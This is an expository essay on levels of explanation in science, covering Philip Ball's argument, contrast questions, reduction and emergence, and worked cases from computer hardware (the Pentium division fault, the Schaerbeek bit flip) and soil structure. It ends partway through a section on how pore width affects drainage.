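# Levels of explanation in science, and how to tell which level a question needs

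## What a level of explanation is, and what Philip Ball argues

In science and the philosophy of science, a level of explanation is a vocabulary of things and regularities (atoms, cells, computer programs, markets) that can be used to answer a why-question. Lower levels describe a thing's parts or physical make-up, and higher levels describe the whole or what it does. Calling a level higher or lower doesn't imply that it is better. Most events have explanations at more than one level. For example, a bushfire may have started both because lightning struck a tree and because a changing climate has made extreme weather more common. The first explanation is at the level of weather, the second is at the level of climate, and they are compatible.

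Scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether one level, usually the lowest, explains better than the rest. The British science writer Philip Ball argues that no single level is best for every question, and that the skill is in finding the right level for each one.

The bushfire example comes from the *Introduction* to the essay collection *Levels of Explanation*, where the philosophers Robertson and Wilson (2024) also contrast it with a case in which two explanations share a level. Suppose a second investigator blames a discarded match. Either the match or the lightning could have lit the fire, but it is very unlikely that both did, so evidence for the match counts against the lightning. The climate doesn't compete with them, because it could not itself have lit the fire. Explanations at the same level only tend to compete (a spark and dry grass are at one level and work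 together), but this tendency gives a rough test. If establishing one explanation gives an investigator reason to doubt another, the two are probably at the same level.

Children seem to grasp the difference between levels of explanation early. A child who asks why and hears an answer usually moves on, or asks why about the answer. Sometimes, though, she repeats her first question because she wants an answer at another level. As Robertson and Wilson point out, more detail of the same sort will not help her, because she already understood the first answer.

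Their more exact definition starts with why-questions and all the answers anyone might offer, right or wrong. It pairs each question with each of its answers, and the relation "is at the same level as" sorts these pairs into groups that do not overlap. Each group is a level. The definition does not guarantee that every question has a correct answer at every level, and Ball's argument depends on some questions having no correct answer at some levels.

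### Contrast questions

The same question can have different meanings. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with the American bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest visits Sutton in prison and asks why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The reply is true but doesn't help the priest, who wanted to know why Sutton robs banks rather than leading an honest life. Sutton instead explains why he robs banks rather than, say, grocers' shops. A contrast question is a why-question that states the alternative, in the form "why this rather than that?"

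Bas van Fraassen had already given the idea a formal shape in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his account a why-question has three components:

- a topic P, which is the fact to explain;
- a contrast class X, a set of alternatives that includes P;
- a relevance relation R, which fixes what sort of thing counts as an answer (a cause, for example, or a purpose).

An answer then has the form "P, in contrast to the other members of X, because A". A must be true, and it must stand in the relation R to P and X together. The question arises only if P is true and the other members of X are false. If X changes while P stays the same, a good answer can become a bad one, which is what went wrong between Sutton and the priest.

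Much of the apparent rivalry between levels disappears once we see that they answer different questions. Lightning explains why the bush burned on Tuesday rather than Wednesday, and climate explains why such fires now come every few years rather than once in a generation. But a difference of level may not always be just a difference in the question.

Another of Garfinkel's examples makes that hard to believe. A fox eats a rabbit. One explanation traces the rabbit's path and shows that it passed close to this fox at this moment. Another cites the large number of foxes in the wood. If the question is why the rabbit died rather than lived, the number of foxes is the better explanation, because a rabbit that took another path would probably have met another fox. The path mainly explains why this fox made the kill here, rather than a different fox somewhere else. If the wood had only one fox,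 the path would be the better explanation of the death, because a different path would very likely have saved the rabbit. People choose which contrast to ask about according to what they want to know, but the facts about foxes then determine which level holds the answer.

### Several things that people call levels

"Level" is a loose metaphor. In *Refining the levels metaphor*, Carl Craver, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis, suggests making it more precise by asking three questions about any use of the word: what kinds of item the speaker is sorting, what relation ranks one item above another, and what places two items on the same level. The answers differ a good deal between the uses that matter here.

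| Kind of level | What people sort | What makes one item higher | What puts two items on the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Objects | It is larger | Roughly equal size, as with puffins and porcupines |
| Part and whole | Things and their components | It contains the other as a part | Membership of the same broad kind, such as cells; in Craver's own account, no positive rule at all |
| Science | Fields and their theories | Its theory follows from the other's, and not the reverse | A shared subject matter |
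| Description | Accounts of one system | It leaves out detail that the other includes | The same degree of detail |
| Explanation | Why-questions paired with answers | It cites the whole or its function where the other cites the parts | Disputed among philosophers |

These orderings conflict in ordinary cases. The yolk of an ostrich egg is a single cell that weighs more than a mouse, so it ranks above the mouse by size but with the mouse's cells by composition. Newtonian physics covers both cricket balls and planets, so it has no single size. Levels of description are the easiest to find. Dropping a decimal place from a measurement is enough to move up a level, though, as Robertson and Wilson remark, nobody learns anything from it. They want levels of explanation to be harder to find, so that finding one is a discovery about which questions a phenomenon supports.

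In 1958, the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam made the classic attempt to get the orderings to match. They divided the world into six layers: social groups, many-celled organisms, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles. Everything in one layer breaks up completely into things from the layer below, and each layer has its own science, from the social sciences at the top to particle physics at the bottom. Oppenheim and Putnam hoped to unify science by explaining what happens in each layer through the theory of the next one down. These explanations can be chained together. If biologists explain organisms by cells, and chemists explain cells by molecules, then molecules explain organisms, and a long enough chain would end in particle physics.

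Few philosophers now defend the scheme as it stands. Robertson and Wilson complain that it resembles Lego, because it lists what contains what but leaves out the balance of interactions among constituents, which gives an atom nearly all of its interesting properties. The sciences also don't keep to their layers. Neuroscientists, for example, sequence proteins, record from single cells and scan whole brains. Craver thinks we should expect this mixing. In *Levels of sciences and theories* he explains that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, so anyone who wants to know how one works has to look at its parts, and then at the parts of those parts. Other critics go further and deny that there is any single hierarchy.

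### Reduction and emergence

Reduction means explaining or deriving what holds at a higher level from what holds at a lower one. In its full form, as Thomas Nagel (1998) states it, the ambition is to explain everything by universal principles that govern the ultimate constituents all things share. The theory of those constituents would then be what he calls the ultimate level of explanation. Reductionists often claim less. The neuroscientist Steven Rose, a critic of reductionism, called it a portmanteau word whose several meanings cause confusion (Rose (1997), in *When making things simple does not always give the right answer*). The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Downward Causation*, separates three of those meanings. A reductionist may hold that the lower-level description is always more complete, that the higher-level description can be derived from it, or that it is the right way to think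 about things.

The differences matter because the evidence for the three is so uneven. Carroll illustrates completeness with a box of fluid that is halved a million times. Atomic theory correctly predicts what happens, but the theory of fluids doesn't, because it treats the fluid as continuous. A litre of water is down to a single molecule after about 85 halvings. Defenders of higher levels should grant that lower-level descriptions tend to hold over a wider range of conditions, but it doesn't follow that the atomic description is the right way to think about plumbing. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists publish short pieces for general readers, uses acidity as its example. One can model acidity with particle physics, but this is inefficient and almost nobody would do it, because particle physics lies two levels down. Chemists use the principles of chemistry and perhaps a little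 atomic physics.

The related term "emergent" describes a pattern that a whole has but none of its parts has alone. Ball's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) gives the example of pedestrians on a crowded pavement. They fall in behind one another, and the crowd forms streams that nobody planned.

A pattern is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts and their interactions, even if the only practical way is to simulate them all and watch. The streams of walkers on a pavement are an example, since computer models of walkers who merely try not to collide produce the same streams. A pattern is strongly emergent if it can't be derived even in principle, with complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. Weak emergence is compatible with reduction by definition, although people often write as if a scientist had to choose between emergence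 and reduction. Only strong emergence contradicts the reductionist's claim that patterns can be derived from their parts.

### Ball's argument in steps

Ball trained in physics and chemistry and was an editor at the journal *Nature* for many years, but his argument is mostly about biology. In *How Life Works* (2023), he argues that there is no unique place to look for the secret of how life works, because life is a system of many levels, each with its own rules and principles. He told the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman on Lux Capital's podcast *The Orthogonal Bet* that there is "no privileged level at which we must look in biology".

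1. Phenomena form a hierarchy.
2. Each level of the hierarchy has regularities of its own.
3. A question belongs to some levels and not to others.
4. So no level answers every question, and choosing the level is a skill.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the world, and would be true or false even if nobody had ever asked a question. Step 4 is about inquiry. Step 3 involves both, like the rabbit example, because a person supplies the question and its contrast, and the world determines where the answer lies.

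Step 1 is the least controversial of the four in biology, though applying Craver's second question to it reveals an oddity. Ball lists genes, proteins, cells, tissues, and larger systems such as the immune system. Cells are parts of tissues, but genes are not parts of proteins; cells use genes to make proteins. So the levels are not all related as parts to wholes. This matters little for Ball's argument, because the later steps require several levels, but those levels don't all have to be ordered by the same relation.

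The argument depends more on step 2. Ball tells Arbesman that the levels have "more or less, autonomous rules", which leaves open how autonomous they are. His article for Quanta Magazine describes an attempt to measure this. Fernando Rosas and Anil Seth of the University of Sussex, with five co-authors, define three ways in which a higher level can be closed off from the details beneath it. Under informational closure, knowing the lower-level details does not improve predictions of what happens at the higher level. Under causal closure, knowing them does not improve control over it either. Fluids come close to meeting both conditions. An engineer who knows a liquid's pressure and viscosity gains nothing useful for predicting or controlling its flow by learning the position of each molecule.

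The third, computational closure, requires that the model at one level can be built by grouping states of the model just below, so that the groups follow a rule of their own. The team's example is a walker who wanders at random through a city whose streets are grouped into neighbourhoods. The grouping works if the chance of passing from neighbourhood A to neighbourhood B is the same from every street in A. Someone who knows only the walker's neighbourhood can then forecast the next neighbourhood as well as someone who knows the street. If the streets are instead grouped by the first letter of their names, the forecast will generally be worse. Both groupings describe the city more coarsely, but only the neighbourhoods have a regularity of their own, so the test can distinguish discovered levels from invented ones.

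Rosas and his colleagues tested the criteria on model systems, including artificial neural networks, but natural systems are harder to assess. Rosas thinks Jupiter's Great Red Spot might meet the criteria, but says nobody can claim so without a proper analysis. Living things seem to meet them only partly. Heart muscle cells contract together as a pump even though they differ considerably in which genes they express and how strongly, yet one wrong letter in a DNA sequence can be catastrophic. Rosas calls such cases leaky and wonders whether organisms benefit from the leaks. Chris Adami, a complex-systems researcher at Michigan State University, applauds the mathematics but has a deeper objection. He is uncomfortable with the idea that the large scale drives the small, because he thinks scientists invent the large-scale variables.

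Adami's objection would turn step 2 into a claim about scientists. A conjecture by the philosopher William Wimsatt, which Craver discusses in *Size levels*, offers a reply. Wimsatt supposes that if one could plot how regular and predictable things are against their size, the curve would have peaks. It would be very high at single atoms and fall on either side, with lower and broader peaks at larger sizes. On this picture, scientists invent their variables but not the peaks, and the variables that work are those near a peak. The conjecture is empirical and could turn out false. If it is right, levels are real but become less distinct at larger sizes, which would fit Ball's "more or less".

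For step 3, Ball relies mainly on medicine, where choosing the wrong level of explanation can mean treating a disease at the wrong level. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip Ball on the Interplay of Science, Society, and the Quest for Understanding* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him what is wrong with a gene-centred view, given that gene editing works. Ball agrees that a single gene is the right place to intervene for some diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia, but says the real cause of many conditions that are more common lies at a higher level.

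The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. Even if every question belongs to some levels and not to others, there might still be one level to which every question belongs. A determined reductionist can agree that astronomy doesn't explain acidity and chemistry doesn't explain orbits, and add that particle physics explains both. To reach his conclusion, Ball needs the stronger claim that for each level, including the lowest, there is some question it fails to answer. This is clearly true in practice, since nobody can run the calculation from particles to a bushfire. It is much harder to establish in principle, and the physicists Steven Weinberg and Philip Anderson have taken different sides on whether the smallest parts explain best. Cases from biology can't settle that disagreement by themselves. If the genome is the wrong place to look for the cause of some trait, that rules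 out only the level of genes, which is far above the lowest level.

The other half of step 4, that choosing is a skill, needs less support, and Ball's other writings explain why people choose badly. One cause is the tools they have. In *Philip Ball on Tom McLeish*, Ball says that someone who owns only a spade will not try to dissect a fly, and may come to insist that digging a hole is the urgent problem and that flies don't matter. Another cause is the division of academic work into disciplines. Ball (2023) writes in *Science as Culture and the Science of Meaning* that the questions people ask about themselves and the world rarely follow the borders between disciplines. A researcher who stays in their home department has therefore in effect picked a level before looking at the question.

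A fair number of reductionists would accept this advice. The biologist Lewis Wolpert of University College London, an outspoken reductionist, considered the cell "just complicated chemistry". In the 1990s he chaired a London conference called The Limits of Reductionism in Biology, which Sara Abdulla covered for *Times Higher Education*. She reported him saying that the trick was to "reduce to the most appropriate, useful and suitable level", so long as that level remained consistent with all the others. The word "suitable" implies that the lowest level does not always explain best. Abdulla also quotes Rose, who saw a problem of translation. In his view, biologists describe the molecule in one language and the organism in another, and then wrongly assume that one of the languages is primary. Wolpert and Rose disagreed about reductionism, but they seem to have differed little on how to choose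 a level.

Wolpert's proviso about consistency is also useful, because Ball's four steps don't include it. A theory of cells that required proteins to break the laws of chemistry would be wrong, no matter how well its level suited the question.

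## A computer, from transistors to programs

A computer is a good first test of Ball's argument because people designed all its levels and wrote down how each works. Biologists can disagree about whether a level exists, but anyone can check a computer's circuit diagram to see that it has logic gates. So if knowing all the levels were enough to show which one explains best, it should be enough for a computer.

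### From a switch to a shopping bill

A transistor is an electronic switch with three terminals. The voltage on one of them, the control terminal, determines whether current can flow between the other two. Most modern chips combine n-type transistors, which conduct when the control voltage is high, with p-type transistors, which conduct when it is low. Physicists explain the difference by how charge moves in silicon, but circuit designers rarely need that level of explanation.

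Four transistors make a NAND gate, a circuit with two inputs and one output. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. Two p-type transistors connect the output to the power supply side by side, so current through either one is enough to raise the output to 1. Two n-type transistors connect the output to ground one after the other, so both have to conduct before the output drops to 0. That happens only when both inputs are 1. (The name is short for "not and".)

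| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers can build any logical function out of NAND gates alone. Adding two one-bit numbers takes five of them. The adder needs two outputs because 1 + 1 in binary is 10. One output gives the sum digit, 0, and the other gives the 1 that carries over to the next column.

- N = NAND(A, B)
- Sum = NAND(NAND(A, N), NAND(B, N))
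- Carry = NAND(N, N)

If A and B are both 1, then N is 0, so the two inner gates in the second line both give 1. The sum is therefore 0, and the carry is 1. To add longer numbers, an engineer gives each column an adder that also accepts the carry from the column to its right, much as in school arithmetic.

A machine instruction is a string of bits that makes the processor do one thing, such as add two stored numbers, by opening some paths through the circuits and closing others. A program is a sequence of these instructions, though programmers usually write in a more readable language that software translates for them. The top level is the user's task. For example, a customer wants to know whether she can afford the items in her online shopping basket, and the program adds up their prices.

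| Rung | A question someone can answer there | A question they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Why does the voltage here drop when the voltages there rise? | Is this circuit a NAND gate? |
| NAND gate | Why is the output 0 rather than 1? | Why did the designer connect this gate to that one? |
| Adder | Why does 1 + 1 give 10? | Why is the processor adding now rather than comparing? |
| Instruction | Why did the processor add at this step? | Why did it go on to add eleven more times? |
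| Program | Why does the total include delivery? | Why did the customer take out the last item? |
| User's task | Why did she take it out before paying? | Why did the total appear in a tenth of a second rather than a minute? |

A description of the transistors leaves the question unanswered, even though the four transistors are the NAND gate, because they are a NAND gate only if high voltage stands for 1. If engineers let low voltage stand for 1, the same four transistors form a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Measuring every current in the circuit would therefore not be enough to tell which gate it was.

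Up to the adder, the components at each level are parts of those at the next. Above the adder, the relation changes because a program doesn't have gates as parts. In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, the mathematician George Ellis (2020) sorts engineered things into levels that run from particles through transistors and processors to whole machines, and his table has no row for programs. The philosopher Christian List (2022) points out in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* that a computer has both physical and computational properties. It therefore doesn't belong to any single level, and the levels are better suited to sorting descriptions of the machine than the machine itself.

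### Why the layers hold

Real voltages are never exactly high or low, because they sag and pick up interference from neighbouring wires. In TTL, a family of 5-volt chips that was standard for decades, a gate has to treat any input above 2 volts as 1 and any input below 0.8 volts as 0. Its own output has to be at least 2.4 volts for a 1 and at most 0.4 volts for a 0. A signal can therefore pick up 0.4 volts of interference on its way to the next gate without changing the result. That gate sends out a clean signal again, so errors in the voltage don't build up, even over thousands of gates. Engineers handle timing in a similar way, using a clock that ticks slowly enough for every signal to settle between ticks. A designer can then ignore which gate was a little late.

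This gives an exact example of screening off. Suppose both inputs of a NAND gate are 1. The actual voltages might be 2.9 and 3.4, or 4.1 and 2.2, and the output is 0 either way. Once someone knows the input bits, the voltages don't help them to predict the output bit:

Pr(output bit | input bits and voltages) = Pr(output bit | input bits)

When this equation holds, the bits screen off the voltages. This is the same idea as the informational closure that Rosas and Seth look for in nature. The screening off applies only to a particular outcome, under particular conditions. The voltages still matter for explaining how much power the gate draws. And if an input drifts to 1.4 volts, which counts as neither 0 nor 1, the output is uncertain and the designer's guarantee no longer applies.

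Software developers follow the same policy at higher levels. The computer scientist Russ Abbott, in *Abstractions and implementations*, describes a "conceptual firewall" between what software offers its users and how it works inside. His examples include the stack, a store in which the last item added is the first removed. Programmers define it by rules, such as the rule that adding an item and then removing one leaves the stack as it was. This rule doesn't refer to memory chips, so a programmer who relies on it can switch to a different kind of memory without changing a line of code.

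Abbott also quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who admitted in 1997 that he had no idea how there could be stable large-scale regularities when so much is going on at the smallest scale. In computers, engineers created the stability with wide voltage margins, slow clocks and strict rules about what one part may assume about another. This explanation doesn't carry over to nature because, as Abbott says, a developer implements an abstraction on purpose, and nature has no purposes. Computers prove that nearly independent levels are possible, but they don't prove that cells or brains have them. Neuroscientists who have studied a microprocessor as if it were a brain have also given reasons to be wary of the comparison.

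### Three faults

A programmer has little reason to think about transistors while everything works. Faults show why the level matters, because an engineer who looks for a fault at the wrong level won't find it.

Suppose the shopping program always leaves out the price of the first item, because the programmer told it to begin with item 1 and the programming language numbers items from 0. Every transistor is working properly, and an engineer with a complete record of their voltages would find nothing wrong with any of them. The total is wrong only because it differs from what the programmer meant to compute. The same error occurs on every computer that runs the program, and changing a 1 to a 0 in one line fixes it.

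The Pentium division fault belongs at a different level. In October 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely, who was studying prime numbers, noticed that his computer sometimes divided wrongly. It had Intel's Pentium processor, then a year old. He found that 1 divided by 824,633,702,441 came out wrong on three different Pentiums and right on older machines. *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* gives the best-known example, from the chip designer Tim Coe. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.3338204, but a faulty Pentium gave 1.3337391. Multiplying that answer by 3,145,727 gives a number 256 less than 4,195,835.

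Coe worked out what had gone wrong without opening a chip, by studying the wrong answers until he could reconstruct the method that produced them. In ordinary long division, someone has to get each digit of the answer right before moving on. The Pentium used a faster method, called SRT, in which a digit can be slightly too high because a later negative digit can correct it. Someone dividing 45,789 by 1,535 might guess 3 as the first digit when it should be 2. The remainder is then negative, the next digit is −1, and three tens minus one makes 29, the correct whole-number answer. Since a guess only has to be close, the processor can look it up in a table using the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder.

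The Pentium did division in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. Let r be the remainder divided by the divisor. At each step the processor looked up a digit q in a table, subtracted q from r and multiplied the result by 4, so the next r was 4(r − q). The method works as long as r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If r is close to 8/3 and the table gives 2, the next r is close to 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, which is still in range. The table had 2,048 cells, and Intel filled the ones it thought were unused with 0, but five of those should have held 2. With 0 in place of 2, the next r is close to 32/3, or about 10.7, and no later digit can bring it back into range.

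A chip's fault can lie in the table its transistors encode rather than in any particular transistor. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff, an engineer who takes old chips apart, used a microscope to look for a division fault in the transistors. To save space, Intel's engineers had compressed the table into 112 rows of logic instead of storing it cell by cell, and a single row could fill as many as 64 cells. So no spot on the chip corresponds to the five missing entries. The corrected chip uses fewer rows (74, based on Shirriff's count of the unused ones). Someone who compared the two chips transistor by transistor would see many differences, but would have to reconstruct the table, as Shirriff did, to understand why one of them gave wrong answers to some divisions.

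Intel said in 1994 that an error in a script had dropped the five entries from the table. Shirriff finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and blames a mathematical mistake in calculating the table's boundary. The two accounts compete because both are answers to the same question at the same level. Shirriff read his count off the chip, so it is hard to dispute. His explanation is less certain because he inferred it from the pattern of gaps, but a script error that dropped only five entries would not explain the other 11.

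The fault cost Intel $475 million, and explaining why requires a level above the chip and its programs. Intel had found the problem in its own tests in May 1994 and considered it trivial, since it affected only about one division in 9 billion. It then offered replacements only to customers who could convince an Intel engineer that they needed the accuracy. Customers were furious, television covered the story, and in December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip. The missing entries explain why the chips were faulty, but Intel's treatment of its customers does more to explain why the fault cost so much.

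The fault in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, was at a lower level than either of these. On the evening of 18 May 2003, election officials there noticed that one candidate had more personal votes than the candidate's entire list had received, which is impossible. A panel of experts, reporting to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2003), traced the error to one polling station, where voters had recorded their choices on magnetic cards. When officials counted the cards again, the candidate's total fell by exactly 4,096.

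That number is 2 to the power 12. A computer stores a count in binary, where each position is worth twice the one before, and the 13th is worth 4,096. If the true count were 300, the computer would store it as 0000100101100. Changing the leading 0 to a 1 makes it 4,396. Only 13 of the numbers from 1 to 8,000 are powers of two, so an error of random size in that range would be a power of two about once in 600 times. Programming mistakes can also produce powers of two, so the experts read the program's source code, and found no instruction that could have caused the error. They also tested the polling station's computer, but found no hardware fault and couldn't reproduce the error. They concluded that a bit in the computer's memory had "very probably" flipped spontaneously.

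A cosmic ray is a plausible cause. When particles from space strike the atmosphere, they produce showers of neutrons, and a neutron that hits silicon can release enough charge to flip a bit. The experts' account of the incident doesn't mention cosmic rays, though by 2007 some journalists were treating them as the settled cause. *Cosmic rays could mean fried chips* (2007), in the Mail & Guardian, said the cause was literally "a strike from the heavens". In a talk covered by Gizmodo, the engineer Bharat Bhuva said only that a cosmic ray could have caused the error, and that investigators usually reach such a diagnosis by ruling everything else out. A flipped bit leaves no mark, so nobody is likely to find more direct evidence of what happened in Schaerbeek now.

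Even here, the physical level answers only some of the questions. It may explain why the bit flipped. Binary notation explains why the error was 4,096 rather than 4,000. The program explains why the wrong count left the polling station, since the programmers hadn't included a second count as a check. The officials caught the error because of a fact about elections, that a candidate can't receive more votes than their own list. If the fifth position had flipped instead, the candidate would have gained only 16 votes, and the officials might not have noticed.

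### How investigators found the level

In all three cases, the level was found by intervention, which means changing one thing, keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the error remains. The shopping program is wrong on any computer, so the fault is in the program. Nicely's division was wrong on every Pentium he tried and right on older processors, so the fault was in the chip's design. In Schaerbeek, the investigators kept both the program and the computer the same, and the error went away by itself, which points to a passing physical event.

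Nobody could have known the answer beforehand. Suspecting the program first is a sensible habit because most faults are programming mistakes, but Nicely would have wasted his time if he had stuck to it. The habit usually works because of screening off, which means that someone who knows the instruction and the numbers can normally predict the result without knowing anything about the chip. With the Pentium, this failed for about one division in 9 billion, where the result also depended on which version of the chip was in the machine. Investigators find out that they need to go down a level only when prediction from the higher level fails.

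### The argument from multiple realisation

None of this shows that the higher levels do anything the lower ones couldn't do in principle. The best-known argument that they do comes from Hilary Putnam. In 1958 he had helped devise the six-layer scheme for reducing everything to particle physics, but by 1967 he was arguing against such reduction. He thought two systems could work in the same way even if one was made of copper and the other of cheese. He was writing about minds, but computers show the point more clearly. In 1959 IBM released the 7090, a transistor version of its vacuum-tube 709. The new machine could run programs written for the old one. Suppose a company runs its payroll program on both, and both print the payslips in alphabetical order.

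In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1999) sets the argument out in three premises. Applied to the payroll program, they are roughly these:

1. Physically different machines can run the same program, and the program explains well what they do: the payslips are in order because the program sorts them.
2. If physically different machines can run it, then an account of the tubes or the transistors can't explain the order of the payslips, or explains it only feebly.
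3. If the higher level explains well what the lower level can't, reductionism is false.

The conclusion is that reductionism is false, and the argument for it depends mostly on premise 2. Putnam supported this premise by saying that the lower-level account of any one event obscures the explanation with irrelevant detail. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, supported it with an argument about laws. Suppose a higher-level science has a law that S₁ brings about S₂. To reduce this law to physics, a scientist needs a bridge law that matches S₁ with a single physical kind P₁, another that matches S₂ with P₂, and a physical law that P₁ brings about P₂. If many physical kinds can realise S₁, the first bridge law becomes "S₁ if and only if P₁ or P₂ or P₃...", and Fodor doubts that laws can be about a list of kinds joined by "or". He says it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates,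 and a law that friction produces heat, but not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

Fodor's main example is money. According to Gresham's law in economics, bad money drives out good. People can pay with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque, and what these payments have in common isn't physical. Fodor accepts that each payment is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, but not that physics sorts events into the groups that economics needs. He also expects the laws of higher-level sciences to have exceptions, which scientists will explain at a lower level. The flipped bit in Schaerbeek fits that expectation because the rule that the counter shows the number of votes had an exception, and the likely explanation is physical.

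### Sober's reply, and what survives

Sober rejects premise 2. He argues that an explanation containing more than someone wants to hear is still an explanation, so a full account of the 709's vacuum tubes would explain the order of its payslips. That account is less general, because it doesn't cover the 7090, but it may have more depth. Sober's own example is smoking. Suppose all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, and one is more dangerous than the other. "He smoked" is then the more general explanation of a man's lung cancer, but naming the carcinogen gives a more accurate probability. The two carcinogens might also cause different tumours that need different treatments, which would make the detail relevant to an oncologist.

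Sober's arithmetic carries over to computers. Suppose the payroll program has a 60 per cent chance of running all night without a breakdown on a machine with tubes, and a 98 per cent chance on a machine with transistors. If a company has equal numbers of each, the program gets through the night 79 per cent of the time:

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79

The figure of 79 per cent is correct for the program in general but wrong for every machine in the building, so the program doesn't screen off the hardware when the question is about breakdowns. Sober thinks this is normal in science and that multiple realisation practically guarantees it. If he is right, the exact screening off in a NAND gate is an unusual result of engineering, and other sciences can't assume they will find it.

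Sober is also unpersuaded by Fodor's objection to "or". If physicists can derive each lower-level law and know which physical states realise S₁ and S₂, then the higher-level law follows and, to Sober, no longer seems mysterious. Many accepted laws can also be restated with "or". For example, saying that water at a given pressure boils above 100°C amounts to saying that it boils at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on. A defender of Fodor can answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while tubes and transistors work differently. Sober accepts this difference but doesn't see why it should prevent a generalisation from being a law.

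Other critics attack premise 3. They say that a reductionist needs only local reductions. On their view, the program on the 709 reduces to tubes, the program on the 7090 reduces to transistors, and nothing else needs reducing. Sober finds this hasty, because it leaves a science's general claims about programs or pain unreduced. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a similar attack, and Block (1996) concluded in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* that much, but not all, of the case against reductionism survived it.

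Reductionists are partly right too. If the physical state of a computer fixes everything else about it, as Putnam and Fodor assumed about the systems they discussed, then someone who knew the complete physical state could predict the output as well as anyone can, and learning which program was running wouldn't improve the prediction. So in a working computer the program and the transistors screen each other off, meaning that once you know either one, the other doesn't help you predict the payslips. The prediction from the physics is more reliable, because it still holds when a tube burns out and the prediction from the program doesn't. A stored program is itself an arrangement of charges in memory, so a complete physical description already includes it, and what computers do looks like weak emergence. Ellis calls it strong emergence, because he holds that algorithms determine the outcome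 in a computer and that physics is therefore incomplete there.

The argument's claim about generality survives, and Sober calls it the kernel of truth. He adds that choosing between generality and depth is a matter of taste, which seems to go too far. That may be true when someone asks only for "an explanation" of the payslips, but taste matters much less when the question is why one thing happened rather than another. If the company's accountant asks why the two machines printed the same list rather than different ones, the useful answer is that they ran the same program. Separate histories of the tubes and the transistors would each be true, but would make the agreement look like a coincidence. (Philosophers call this demand for the right amount of detail proportionality, and have tried to make it precise.) If she asks why the 709 took so much longer than the 7090, the explanation is the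 709's vacuum tubes, since both machines ran the same program.

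## Soil, from mineral grains to landscapes

Engineers design a computer's levels and keep them separate with voltage margins and clocks. Soil wasn't designed, so any levels it has come from minerals, water and living things interacting over time, and they may not be as clearly separated.

Soil scientists call mineral grains clay if they are narrower than about 0.002 millimetres, silt if they are between that and about 0.05 millimetres wide, and sand if they are larger, up to about 2 millimetres. Organic molecules from dead plants and microbes stick to the clay, and the mixture clumps into aggregates, the crumbs and clods that a gardener breaks up by hand. Pores within and between the aggregates hold air and water. A deep enough pit exposes the soil profile, a stack of layers that differ in colour and texture. Profiles vary across a field, and fields belong to landscapes with their own slopes,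 climate and history.

### Why a clod holds together

When someone drops a dry clod into a glass of water, the water rushes into its pores and squeezes the air inside until the air pushes the clod apart. Some clods collapse within a minute and others keep their shape. In many soils organic matter makes the difference. Tisdall and Oades (2012), in *Landmark Papers*, a reprint of their 1982 article, sort the organic binding agents into three groups by how long they last:

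- transient agents, mainly polysaccharides, which are sugary glues that decompose quickly;
- temporary agents, which are roots and hyphae (the threads of fungi);
- persistent agents, which are resistant organic compounds attached to metals, and polymers that cling tightly to mineral surfaces.

In their model, an aggregate is made of clumps within clumps, each roughly a tenth as wide as the one that contains it. Victorian Resources Online's *Principal Binding Agents* lists what mainly holds the clumps together at each size.

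| Clump | Approximate width | Main binding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Large aggregate | 2 mm | Plant roots and fungal threads |
| Small aggregate | 0.2 mm | Decayed roots and fungal threads |
| Cluster inside a small aggregate | 0.02 mm | Microbial remains and humus |
| Packet of clay | 0.002 mm | Organic substances and metal oxides on mineral surfaces |

Tisdall and Oades draw the line between large and small aggregates at 0.25 millimetres, because the two respond differently to farming. Crop rotations control the large aggregates by affecting how roots grow and how fast organic carbon breaks down. The stability of the small aggregates seems to be a characteristic of the soil, regardless of how it is farmed.

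The level needed to explain why a clod of soil holds together depends on what the clod is being compared with. Suppose a farmer puts two clods in water, one from a pasture and one from the field next to it, which has the same soil but which she ploughs every year. The pasture clod holds, while the other collapses into crumbs less than a quarter of a millimetre wide, which stay intact. If she asks why only the pasture clod held, the explanation is that roots and fungal threads bind it, and her ploughing has broken these up in the other field. Explaining why the other clod broke into small crumbs rather than loose clay requires looking at the minerals and what sticks to them.

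The chemistry of the glue alone doesn't explain even the strength of a single aggregate, which also depends on where the glue is. *Stabilizing effect of organic matter* describes work from the 1970s in which researchers found that organic matter strengthened aggregates most when it lay in pores 0.015 to 0.05 millimetres wide.

### Why a field floods

A field can flood because rain arrives faster than the soil can drain it. The water drains through pores, and the width of a pore matters more than most people would guess. If a pore is a straight cylinder full of slowly moving water, the flow through it is

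Q = πr⁴ΔP / 8ηL

Here Q is the volume of water per second, r is the pore's radius, L is its length, ΔP is the pressure difference that drives the water through it, and η is the water's viscosity. Q grows with the fourth power of r because the pore's cross-sectional area and the water's average speed each grow with r². The speed increases because water sticks to the walls, and in a wider pore more of the water is far from them. A pore ten times wider therefore carries ten thousand times the flow.

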